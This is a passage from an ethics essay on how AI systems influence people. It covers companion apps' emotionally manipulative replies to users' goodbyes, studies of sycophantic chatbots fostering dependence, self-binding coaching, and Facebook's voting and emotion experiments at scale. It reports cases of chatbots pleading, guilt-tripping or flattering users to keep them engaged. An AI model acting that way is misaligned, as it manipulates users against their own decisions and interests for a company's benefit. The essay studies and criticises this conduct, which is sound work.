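These standards can lead to opposite conclusions. A campaign's chatbot that would oppose the tram line regardless of what the line cost uses arguments, but evidence does not affect which side it takes. Its listeners may also respond poorly to evidence, since they seem unable to tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. By contrast, a surgeon who says "90 percent survive" only when an operation is unusually safe influences patients through framing, but chooses that framing based on the facts.

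If what matters is whether people come to believe things for good reasons, evidence-responsiveness looks like the better standard. It also explains what is wrong with flooding people with true claims, because a chatbot could do that whichever side had the better case. Developers can also test for it by giving a model two versions of a report on the tram line, one in which the line is cheap and popular and one in which it is neither, and checking whether the model's advice changes. A model that recommends the tram in both cases is not relying on the report.

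But people can check arguments, an advantage this comparison leaves out. A voter who doubts a claim about the tram's cost can ask for the source, look it up or show it to a friend who knows about transport, even a month later if they saved the conversation. The surgeon's patient has no such way to find out whether the surgeon chooses the word "survive" carefully or uses it for every operation. Other people can check arguments too. Hackenburg and colleagues were able to check 466,769 claims because the chatbots had written them down, whereas with a framing effect they could have checked only the wording.

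This is a good reason to prefer arguments, but its strength depends on whether people can inspect them. A claim with a link to a public report is easy to check, while checking an unsourced claim among 36 others is possible in principle but impractical. Readers also can't easily tell from a transcript what the speaker left out.

I think we should judge an influence by whether it responds to evidence, and that inspection matters because it lets people find out whether it does. Being an argument is therefore not enough to make an influence acceptable. Users must also be able to examine the argument with the time and knowledge they have, and the speaker must not hide which side they are on or who is paying for the chatbot.

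An assistant asked about the tram line could give a voter the two or three strongest considerations on each side, with sources and a note on which figures are disputed. The results from the slowed-down chatbot suggest that short replies would also make the assistant less persuasive, which doesn't matter if its aim is to inform. Some voters will want more, and withholding the rest to protect them would be a more familiar kind of paternalism. The assistant can offer the full list and let them decide how much to read.

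## Companion apps that delay a goodbye, and coaching the user asked for

Feelings can respond to evidence, just as beliefs can. Someone who fears a dog because they think it bit a neighbour will usually relax on learning that a different dog did it. A ban on all emotional influence would therefore rule out acceptable appeals too, so developers need a way to tell them from unacceptable ones.

Suppose a user tells a companion app that they have to go, and the app replies that it will be lonely without them. Now suppose a smoker asks an assistant to message her at nine every evening, when she usually gives in. She asks it to praise her for each day without a cigarette and, if she says she is about to buy a packet, to describe her father's last months with emphysema. The app's reply seems more objectionable, even though the description of her father is far more upsetting.

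### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In one set of 2,650 chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 23 percent instead of just closing the app, and they were more likely to do so in longer conversations. A goodbye gives the app a last chance to keep the user, and most of these companies earn more when people stay longer.

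The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, and ended every conversation with a goodbye. In five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

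The audit can't show why the apps reply like this. Developers may have instructed them to, or the behavior may have emerged in training. Regular users may also get different replies from the ones GPT-4o got after four exchanges.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion app for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The app gave one of six replies, chosen at random. People could end the conversation with a prominent button. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

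| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

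All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain why they wrote back after all five. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it. One person whose companion had "grabbed" them offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

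These results partly reflect how people ordinarily converse. Most people who are told there is one more thing will ask what it is, while a neutral goodbye gives them nothing to respond to. An extra minute or so is also a small loss. But the participants had only just started using the companion, and guilt might more strongly affect someone who has talked to one every day for a year.

The hint kept people chatting longest, but it didn't make them want to quit the app any more than the neutral reply did. Companies therefore can't rely on customer losses as a warning sign about the most effective tactic.

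### What flattery does

Flattery works by making people feel approved of or understood. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. On seven-point scales, people whose side it took felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

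In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, the chatbot affected people's judgement about as strongly when it wrote in a neutral, machine-like style as when it wrote in a friendly one. The chatbot's agreement seems to matter more than its warmth, so a developer could probably keep a friendly tone without misleading people about their quarrels.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, so disapproval may explain some of the difference by making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral one did.

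Ibrahim and colleagues found more worrying effects when they assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In another study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and the 55 percent who preferred the flattering one tended to say that it understood them best.

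People seem to cope better with flattery when the advice contains information they lack. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment covering 30 tasks, such as investing and sharing money. Slanted advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A more flattering version weakened this effect, and people found it less useful. A chatbot can give users information about investing that they don't have, but its only information about a quarrel comes from one side, which may be why flattery does more damage there.

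Developers who reduce flattery may lose some goodwill. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot lower than an ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.8 points on respect and 0.5 points on trust.

### Whether the feeling fits the facts

One way to distinguish the smoker's coach from the companion app is to ask, following Noggle's account of manipulation, whether the feeling each evokes suits the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if they plan to do something seriously immoral.

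The smoker's fear is warranted because smoking does cause emphysema, and she deserves praise for a day without cigarettes. Guilt about closing an app would be warranted only if closing it harmed someone. The plea is no evidence of harm, because everyone assigned to it in the experiment received the same sentence, whatever they had talked about. Similarly, flattery is no evidence that the user was right if the chatbot would have taken their side regardless of what they had done.

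But whether an emotion fits the facts does not fully explain what is wrong with the farewells. Anger is a reasonable response to a chatbot that won't accept a goodbye, and it still kept people writing. A fitting emotion can also serve someone else's purposes. An article in Stuff describes a hypothetical nurse, exhausted and behind on her bills, who asks her employer's chatbot whether to take extra shifts at reduced pay. Worry about her debts or her health would fit the facts. But if the chatbot dwelt on her debts because the hospital was short of staff, it would still be using her for the hospital's benefit.

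### Whose interest it serves

The nurse's case suggests asking who benefits from the influence. The coach promotes a goal the smoker already has, while a companion app that pleads with a user to stay mainly benefits the company.

Good intentions don't justify pressure to stay, because a companion that pleaded with a lonely user for their own good would still be trying to overturn their decision. Profit alone doesn't make influence wrong either, since the smoker may happily pay for her coach. It becomes a problem when the company's interest conflicts with hers. A coach that charges by the month loses a customer once she no longer needs it, so its developer has a reason to make her depend on the praise.

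Users' preferences are not a reliable guide to their interests either. Most people in the test by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the flattering chatbot, but they could not have known that weeks of flattery might leave them less content with their friends.

### What people have authorised

Unlike the smoker, who asked for her messages, the app's user did not ask it to plead with them to stay. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) tested pre-authorization, the looser permission that people give to sources who share their worldview.

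In one story, 428 Americans imagined that a phone app had a strong influence on their eating habits. For some, the app sent text messages with reasons to eat healthily, and for others it flashed subliminal pictures of healthy food. A local health centre had recommended the app. Some read that they were a "health nut" who used the centre regularly, and others read that they had never used the centre.

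People objected less when the app gave reasons than when it used hidden pictures, and less when it came from a centre they trusted. They even found hidden pictures from a trusted centre somewhat more welcome than reasons from an unfamiliar one. In another story, about a mayoral election, whether the influencer gave reasons mattered more.

One weakness of the eating story is that a health nut presumably also wants to eat well, so people may have approved because they shared the goal, not because they trusted the centre. Either explanation would support the smoker's coach, which helps with a goal she chose. But people can feel comfortable with an influence they haven't agreed to.

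The difference matters because a chatbot can create the trust. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side. If trust counted as permission, a company could flatter people to get permission to influence them.

Explicit agreement is harder to manufacture, if people know what they are agreeing to. The smoker chose the goal, the method and the time. Her request covers a description of emphysema at nine o'clock, but not a remark at breakfast that her children will grow up without a mother. A clause in an app's terms of service that permits "emotionally engaging content" would authorise very little, since few users would read it or guess what it allows.

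People can also consent to feelings that don't fit the facts. Someone might ask a companion app to play a lover who begs them to stay, much as an audience agrees to cry over invented characters. But the apps in the audit used these tactics after four exchanges, before the simulated user had asked for anything like that.

### Arranging to be influenced later

The smoker binds herself by booking the messages in advance, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. She expects to judge badly at nine o'clock, so in the morning, when she thinks she judges well, she arranges for the messages to influence her later.

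Self-binding can make an otherwise objectionable influence acceptable, because it carries out the person's own decision. For example, a friend might manipulate a woman out of returning to an abusive partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may support her autonomy overall while undermining it in the short term, which would explain why it would be better to help her in some other way. If she had asked her friend beforehand to talk her out of going back by any means, she would have much less reason to complain.

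Self-binding becomes difficult when the person later objects. Suppose the smoker tells the assistant at nine to leave her alone. She could use the same words whether she is feeling the temptation she predicted or her mother died that afternoon and she can't face the message tonight.

Her morning decision doesn't take priority just because it came first. She may have made it in a rush of shame after seeing her doctor, and she may be calmer in the evening. There is more reason to follow the morning decision if she predicted this objection, if the craving usually passes within an hour, and if she has been glad of the messages on other evenings. But Ulysses's crew ignored his pleas because obeying them would have killed everyone on board, and one lapse in a long attempt to quit does not give the assistant a comparable reason to ignore her.

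A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by treating a request to stop tonight's messages separately from a request to cancel the whole plan. The assistant would stop for the evening as soon as she asked. Cancelling the plan could take effect the next morning, if she had chosen that rule herself. She would keep most of the benefit, since one bad evening wouldn't end the plan, and the assistant would never argue with someone who had told it to stop.

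### Whether the user can leave

An assistant that kept coaching a user after she objected would be doing roughly what the companion apps do. An unwelcome emotional appeal does limited harm if the person can leave the conversation. The apps' replies to a goodbye make leaving harder, so they also weaken the user's protection against anything else the apps might do.

Participants in the farewell experiment had a button for leaving in plain view, but many wrote back anyway, often out of politeness. To make leaving easy for people who treat a chatbot as company, the chatbot must also accept their goodbye.

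However, people leave only when they notice something wrong. Flattery is pleasant, and its effect on a friendship may take weeks to appear, so being free to leave offers little protection against it. The smoker's coach differs from the apps that delay a goodbye mainly because the user agreed to it and can easily quit. Developers judging flattery have to rely more on whether the approval fits the facts and helps the user.

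### Buss on manipulation and seduction

Sarah Buss, whose view came up earlier in connection with falling in love, would reject one explanation of what is wrong with the farewells, namely that they violate the user's autonomy. Her argument, from a 2005 article, runs roughly as follows:

1. People govern themselves when they act on their own view of what they have reason to do.
2. That view always depends on incomplete information and on feelings whose causes people don't fully know, and they normally govern themselves all the same.
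3. The target of manipulation or seduction also acts on their own view.
4. It makes no difference to self-government whether another person or mere chance shaped that view.
5. So manipulation and seduction need not violate autonomy, and when they are wrong, something else must explain why.

Martin and Strudler report in *Much Ado About Truth* that she takes a similar view of deception, denying that its apparent clash with autonomy is the "key" to why it is sometimes wrong. On her view, a user who stays to hear the "one more thing" is simply curious and has decided to stay.

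The best reply targets the fourth step. A downpour can keep a guest at a party without anyone influencing when the guest leaves, but a host who starts a new story whenever the guest reaches for their coat does influence it. The guest may reason equally well in both cases, but in the second the evening follows someone else's plan. On this reply, autonomy requires some control over who directs one's life as well as the ability to reason. Martin and Strudler also disagree with Buss about how much autonomy explains. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* appeals to autonomy to argue that some seduction is always prima facie wrong, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperation.

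This reply can also account for why people enjoy being seduced. People who flirt usually know what is going on and join in willingly, so they have more or less authorised it. By contrast, the app's user had just announced a decision to leave.

Buss may still be right that autonomy is not the whole explanation. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks it is less central to small-scale personal relationships, although it sets limits on them. A friend who says "Stay a bit longer, I'll miss you" does nothing wrong if it is true. The app exploits the good manners people learned from such friendships. The argument from respect can accommodate a smaller role for autonomy, because the requirement to address one another as reasoners makes no reference to it.

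### Children and people in distress

Consent carries less weight when someone is too young or too distressed to judge what they are agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism notes that the law may require a child to have a blood transfusion against the child's religious beliefs, and may let the authorities confine people who are a danger to themselves.

Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers say they have talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. De Freitas and colleagues note that adolescents make up a large share of companion users and may be more open to emotional influence, but they tested only adults.

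Distress also makes it harder to tell whether heavy use is doing harm. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot use made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users feared its constant agreement would encourage harmful thoughts, while others valued the chatbot as therapeutic support.

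An assistant should sometimes refuse a request for emotional pressure if the user's consent counts for less. A 13-year-old who asks it to shame her whenever she eats has set a goal, a method and a time, just as the smoker did. The assistant should still refuse, as it should for an adult who shows signs of an eating disorder.

Distress can also justify an influence that the person has not authorised. If a user who has been talking about suicide writes "goodbye", the assistant should ask whether they are safe and urge them to contact someone who can help, even if they have told it to stop. Like the companion apps' pleas, this comes as the user is leaving and may arouse strong feelings. But the alarm is warranted, and the assistant is trying to connect the person with other people instead of keeping them in the app.

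An assistant often can't tell whether a user is 14 or 40, so protections that depend on knowing a user's age will miss many children. An assistant that by default accepts an ordinary goodbye, without pleading with the user to stay, protects users of any age, and adults who enjoy a clingy companion can still ask for one.

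## Facebook's mass experiments and the question of scale

When a developer changes how an assistant responds to a goodbye, every user gets the new response at once. No doctor, employer or friend can influence so many people with one decision. Most arguments about manipulation concern a single influencer and a single target, so it is unclear whether they need to change when the same influence reaches a billion people. Two Facebook experiments are relevant because they measured the effect of a very weak influence on a very large number of people.

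### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, every adult American who opened Facebook "unwittingly" took part in an experiment (National Geographic, *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*). *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million users saw a message above their news feed that encouraged them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and profile pictures of up to six friends who had done so. A second group of about 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 people saw no message.

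The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The message with the pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. The message without them had no measurable effect, although the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect of half a point.

So most of the effect seems to have come from the friends' faces. The pictures contained nothing about the candidates or the issues, and they probably influenced people more through social pressure than through deliberation. They did give people some information, though, and a few users may have reasoned that they should do their share if their friends had.

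In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) report a similar experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the turnout of people assigned to the message | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra voters among those people | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra voters among their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Estimated total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

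The effect per person was smaller in 2012, but the message directly mobilised more people because Facebook had grown. These totals leave out anyone the researchers could not match to a voting record. If the 2010 message had worked equally well on all 60 million people who saw it, it would have directly produced about 234,000 extra voters instead of 60,000.

The totals may also be too high. Most of the 2010 figure comes from close friends, and the estimated effect on them was only slightly larger than chance alone could have produced. In 2012 the direct effect was statistically significant only after the researchers took people's past voting into account. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a single message can bring tens of thousands of people to the polls than that it can bring hundreds of thousands.

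### Hidden posts and the dispute over consent

In January 2012, Facebook spent a week hiding some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether moods spread between people who are not talking to each other. For some users, each post containing a positive word had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden on any one viewing of the feed. For others, the same applied to posts containing a negative word. Comparison groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

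People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. No effect was larger than about 0.02 standard deviations.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions influence our moods. But they counted words in posts instead of asking people how they felt, so some users may only have matched their friends' tone. The program they used also classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so a post about being "not happy" could count as positive. They argued that even their smallest effect, 0.001 standard deviations, mattered at Facebook's size because it would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

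The paper caused a dispute about consent. The researchers said users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company did not have to follow the US government's research rules. But he expressed concern that Facebook's practices "were not fully consistent" with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

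The Data Use Policy is a weak defence of the experiment, because accepting a policy about data is not agreeing to let a company hide friends' good news to see whether users become gloomier. A better defence is that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw. If it had changed the ranking for everybody without measuring the result, it would have influenced more people, and nobody would have learned anything. However, this defends the experiment only if the ordinary ranking was acceptable. One could equally conclude that the ranking also needed more consent than users had given.

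AI companies now have a much larger audience than Facebook had in these experiments. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about 20 times the number who saw the voting message. An effect of 0.39 percentage points on that many people would change the behaviour of 4.7 million. This is only an illustration, since the users live in many countries and a chatbot works differently from a banner. But people use an assistant week after week, while the banner appeared for one day. An assistant also writes its own replies, whereas Facebook mostly rearranged what people's friends had written.

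### Whether tiny effects count

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if no one would notice the effect of that act alone. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns the dial on one victim's machine a thousand times, until the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns all thousand dials by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If imperceptible effects did not matter, none of the torturers would be doing anything wrong, which is absurd. The same argument counts against a company's claim that it need not worry about an influence too weak for anyone to notice.

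The comparison with an AI assistant is imperfect. Each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony because a thousand tiny increases in pain add up. An assistant that gets every user to spend an extra euro a month spreads its effect over many people, and none of them ends up much worse off.

Philosophers disagree about whether small losses to many people can add up to something as bad as a large loss to one. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful shocks in a television station during a World Cup match, who can be rescued only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint that compares with his. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers harm to groups as well as individuals, although the European Commission says the effects on individuals must still be significant.

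Two kinds of influence avoid this disagreement. In the first, the tiny effects all fall on the same person, as they might when someone talks to an assistant every day for ten years. This is close to Parfit's case, except that the increases come from one source. In the second, tiny effects on many people combine into a single outcome that matters a great deal to them, such as an election result. Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida, and so the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A company that moved a few thousand votes there could not excuse itself by saying it had hardly influenced any one voter.

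### One push or 100 million

The size of the combined effect depends heavily on whether people are all pushed the same way. Suppose each of 100 million voters receives a push that raises or lowers their chance of voting for a certain candidate by 0.1 percentage points.

If the pushes come from friends, hairdressers and colleagues who favour either candidate equally often and do not influence one another, most of them cancel out. The typical net shift is the standard deviation of the total:

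0.001 × √100,000,000 = 10 votes

If a single source pushes everyone in the same direction, nothing cancels out:

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 votes

The common source pushes each voter no harder than the independent pushes do, but the net shift is 10,000 times as large. In a state with six million voters, the common source would move 6,000 votes, while the independent pushes would move two or three.

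Competition between AI companies might seem to solve the problem. Suppose *k* companies share *n* voters equally, and each company pushes all its users by *d* in a direction unrelated to the others. The typical net shift is then:

*d* × *n* / √*k*

| Independent sources | Voters reached by each | Typical net shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 10 votes |
| 100 | 1 million | 10,000 votes |
| 10 | 10 million | about 32,000 votes |
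| 1 | 100 million | 100,000 votes |

Ten competing companies would still produce almost a third of the shift that a monopoly would. This assumes their slants are independent, which seems unlikely. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models changed people's political opinions in very similar ways, and Röttger and colleagues found that three models distorted people's writing in the same direction. Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods, so the models probably share many biases.

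Human influences aren't independent either. Newspapers, churches and television channels have long pushed large audiences in one direction. But readers usually know their newspaper's slant, whereas most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Anthropic also recognises in its rules for its models that an AI talking with so many people could have outsized effects on society.

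Counting votes can also miss some effects of a source that many people share. A flattering assistant might push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. The net shift would be close to zero, but both sides would be more certain and perhaps less willing to compromise.

### Power over a population

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think that critics of online influence focus too much on its effects on individuals. They discuss "automated influence", the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with messages or recommendations intended to shape their behaviour. They call a criticism of this practice interactional if it concerns wrongs to particular people, such as manipulation. A structural criticism concerns how the practice distributes power, knowledge and resources in a society, along with effects that are trivial for each person but serious in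 total.

They find the interactional criticism fairly weak for most online advertising. An advertisement is unlikely to change a given person's behaviour, and the person usually loses little if it does. They worry more about "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt will probably fail but the attempts together reliably shift a group. This lets a few people steer whole populations without legitimate authority.

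In their view, individual consent cannot supply that authority, partly because refusing makes so little difference. A model trained on data from a fifth of users may predict the rest well, so someone who declines to share their data is nearly as exposed as everyone else. Similarly, someone who stops using an AI assistant avoids its influence on their own opinions but still lives under the government that its other users elect.

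Benn and Lazar add that the influence could damage democracy even if it didn't work. People tend to think that others are easier to manipulate than they are themselves. If they believe that half the country has been manipulated, they may stop thinking its opinions are worth answering. For the most part, only the companies have the data that could show whether this suspicion is justified.

Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, develop a similar idea with a case from Trinidad and Tobago. Voting there tends to follow ethnic lines, and elections are often close. Before the 2010 election, a pensioner named Percy Villafana crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. The gesture became the symbol of a protest movement called "Do So!" The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which was working for the mainly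 Indo-Caribbean party, secretly amplified the movement with graffiti that seemed to come from young people.

In a recorded sales talk, the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the aim was to spread apathy among all young people. He expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay at home, while young Indo-Caribbeans would vote because their parents told them to. He claimed this had swung the election by about 6 percent. But he was selling the firm's services and was known to exaggerate. Pham and colleagues say it is unclear whether such campaigns work.

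They call this "emergent manipulation". Adapting Klenk's account, they say that someone manipulates a group by trying to get it to do something while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to do it. The manipulation is emergent if it can't be reduced to manipulating particular people. Cambridge Analytica did not care which young voters stayed at home, as long as enough did. It also hid behind a real protest, so people received the message from sources they trusted.

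According to Pham and colleagues, such a campaign can make an election less legitimate without seriously reducing anyone's autonomy. They illustrate this with an assembly whose members all want to build a school. Rumours spread that some will not contribute, so each member decides the plan is hopeless and votes against it. Every member acts reasonably on what they know, but the assembly rejects a school that all its members wanted.

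The example shows that a group can fail even when its members reason well, but some people in Trinidad and Tobago may still have been wronged as individuals. A young voter who stayed home in protest, without knowing that a political party's consultants had encouraged it, could reasonably complain of being used. The campaign plainly fails the disclosure test for that voter. So the idea of emergent manipulation is most useful for explaining a harm to the electorate beyond any wrong done to individuals.

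The calculation about votes also omits effects on how much citizens trust one another. Pham and colleagues describe how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, ran pages for opposing American audiences, including "Blacktivist" and "Secured Borders". Pushes in opposite directions may cancel out in an election result, but each can still make people trust their fellow citizens less.

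### Domination without bad intentions

A company can have too much power over people even if it never misuses that power. Neo-republican political philosophers hold that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, as a slave is unfree even under a kind master. Facebook's reminder to vote did not favour a party, but the company could have shown it only in districts where one party was strong, and users would have had no easy way to find out.

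Governments that nudge face the same objection. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) discusses the worry that nudging creates "alien control", in which some people can impose their will on others. He answers that governments can avoid this if their nudges are suitably transparent and under democratic control. The upper house of the Dutch parliament, for example, voted 38 to 36 to make organ donation the default (LSE, *The power to nudge*, 2018). Dutch voters could follow that debate, and they can elect politicians to reverse the decision.

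Schmidt also points out that private companies nudge people all the time, so government nudges need not pose a special problem for democracy. This is a reasonable defence of governments, but not of AI companies. By Schmidt's own conditions, a company's power to nudge is harder to justify than a government's, because nobody elected the people who decide how an assistant presents a disputed question, and outsiders often can't see how they decided.

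Users can switch to another assistant, which limits a company's power, though less than a vote would. Switching protects only the people who leave, and they have to notice a problem first.

### Nudges that learn

Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, coined the term for a kind of influence more flexible than a pension default. Software finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to decide what each person sees. *Hypernudge* describes the aim as channelling people's attention and decisions in the directions the designer prefers. The system keeps adjusting to how each person responds. An employee who ignored one version of a pension offer would see another, perhaps at a time of day when similar employees had signed up.

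This makes the evidence on single nudges an unreliable guide to what such a system could achieve. Suppose there are ten versions of a message, and each persuades a different 2 percent of people. Sending everyone the same version would persuade 2 percent. A system that learned which version works on each person would persuade 20 percent with the same messages. Real systems cannot match people to messages this well. Personalisation added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though those models did not learn from people over months.

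Continual updating also makes it harder for a company to be open about how it influences people. An employer can explain a default to its staff in a paragraph, but if a system changes its approach for each person every day, the company may not know which nudge a particular user received or why it worked. It could still disclose what the system is designed to achieve, which may be more useful to people than the wording of a past nudge.

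Scale helps with optimisation by letting a company measure effects too small for most others to detect. A researcher needs around 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of finding an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, about the largest in the Facebook emotion study. Few doctors or pension providers could run such a test, but OpenAI could run it on one in every 15,000 of its weekly users.

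This matters for the narrower version of the argument from respect, which covers only influence chosen for its effect. A doctor who doesn't know that one tone of voice is slightly more persuasive than another hasn't chosen it for that reason, but a company that tested both and kept the more persuasive one has. A company could also use the same tests to find and remove a slant, so its purpose in running them is what matters.

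### Control or narrower values

*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) argues that most targeted advertising does not seem to work, and so rejects critics' frequent claim that targeted technology already controls people. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental. The share of people who click on banner advertisements has fallen from 44 percent when they first appeared in 1994 to less than 1 percent today, possibly because constant exposure has taught people to ignore them.

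But clicks are a poor measure of influence. As White recognises, a company may advertise to make its brand seem fashionable, and this can succeed without anyone clicking. Chatbot users may also find it harder to learn to ignore an influence that is part of the answer they asked for. The failures of advertising are a good reason to doubt claims about mind control, but they don't show that an assistant's influence is equally weak.

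White thinks the real danger is that people come to care about a narrower range of things. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the first stage "value capture". Someone who wants to be healthy buys a fitness tracker, and after a while they think about their step count instead of their health. In the second stage, "value collapse", they stop paying attention to anything the number leaves out. They may not notice that they are sleeping badly, because their idea of health no longer includes sleep.

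Some experimental evidence supports the claim that values direct attention in this way. White cites a 2011 study in which participants earned money for finding a particular colour. In a later task, that colour slowed them down even though it was irrelevant. This falls far short of showing that an app can change a person's idea of health, as White partly concedes.

An assistant that helps a smoker quit could have a similar effect by counting her days without a cigarette. The count may help at first, but if she smokes on day 41, she might lie to the assistant to keep her count and lose the chance to talk about what went wrong. Nobody has controlled her, and the count was accurate until she lied. The developer can also put a number ahead of helping her quit by judging the assistant on how often people use it, since a successful quitter eventually needs it less.

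Scale could make such a narrowing harder to escape. People often discover what their own measure leaves out by talking to someone who uses a different one. If everyone's assistant uses the same measure, fewer people will use a different one.

### What scale does not change

One reply to all these arguments is that the wrong done to each person is the same at any scale. If an assistant gives a user a slightly misleading impression, that user has the same complaint whether the assistant has one other user or a billion.

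Benn and Lazar go further and argue that mass manipulation may wrong each person less, because each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a manipulator tries the same weak trick on many people and it works on one of them. The people it failed on have only a minor complaint. Benn and Lazar think a successful attempt is not much more serious than a failed one with the same chance of success, so the person it worked on has a weaker complaint than someone manipulated by a trick that was almost certain to work.

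This reply underestimates what the manipulator knows. If a company uses a trick on a billion people, and the trick has a one in a thousand chance of working on each, the company can be practically certain of changing about a million minds, even though it doesn't know whose. If a factory's smoke was sure to kill someone in the city, we would not excuse it on the grounds that each resident ran only a tiny risk. Still, the reply is right that scale does not make respectful influence disrespectful. Scale adds more wrongs of the same kind, along with harms to the public that no single user could complain of.

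Another reply is that scale multiplies benefits too. If a warm tone got one in every thousand of 100 million smokers to quit, it would help 100,000 people. A developer who refused to use that tone over worries about scale would have to justify that to the smokers. This argument is strong where the goal is as widely shared as quitting smoking, but weaker in politics, where people disagree about which effects are benefits.

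Mistakes are also harder to learn from when everyone gets the same advice. When a thousand doctors give slightly different advice, some will be wrong, but patients and researchers can compare the results. If one assistant gives everybody the same bad advice, there are no other results to compare, and the mistake may reach millions before anyone recognises it.

A company can also point out that doing nothing has mass effects. If the estimates are right, leaving out the voting message in 2010 would have meant 340,000 fewer votes. An assistant that lists two candidates has to put one first. Like the subway passenger who can't avoid bumping into people, the company can't avoid having some influence, but this doesn't excuse every choice it makes.

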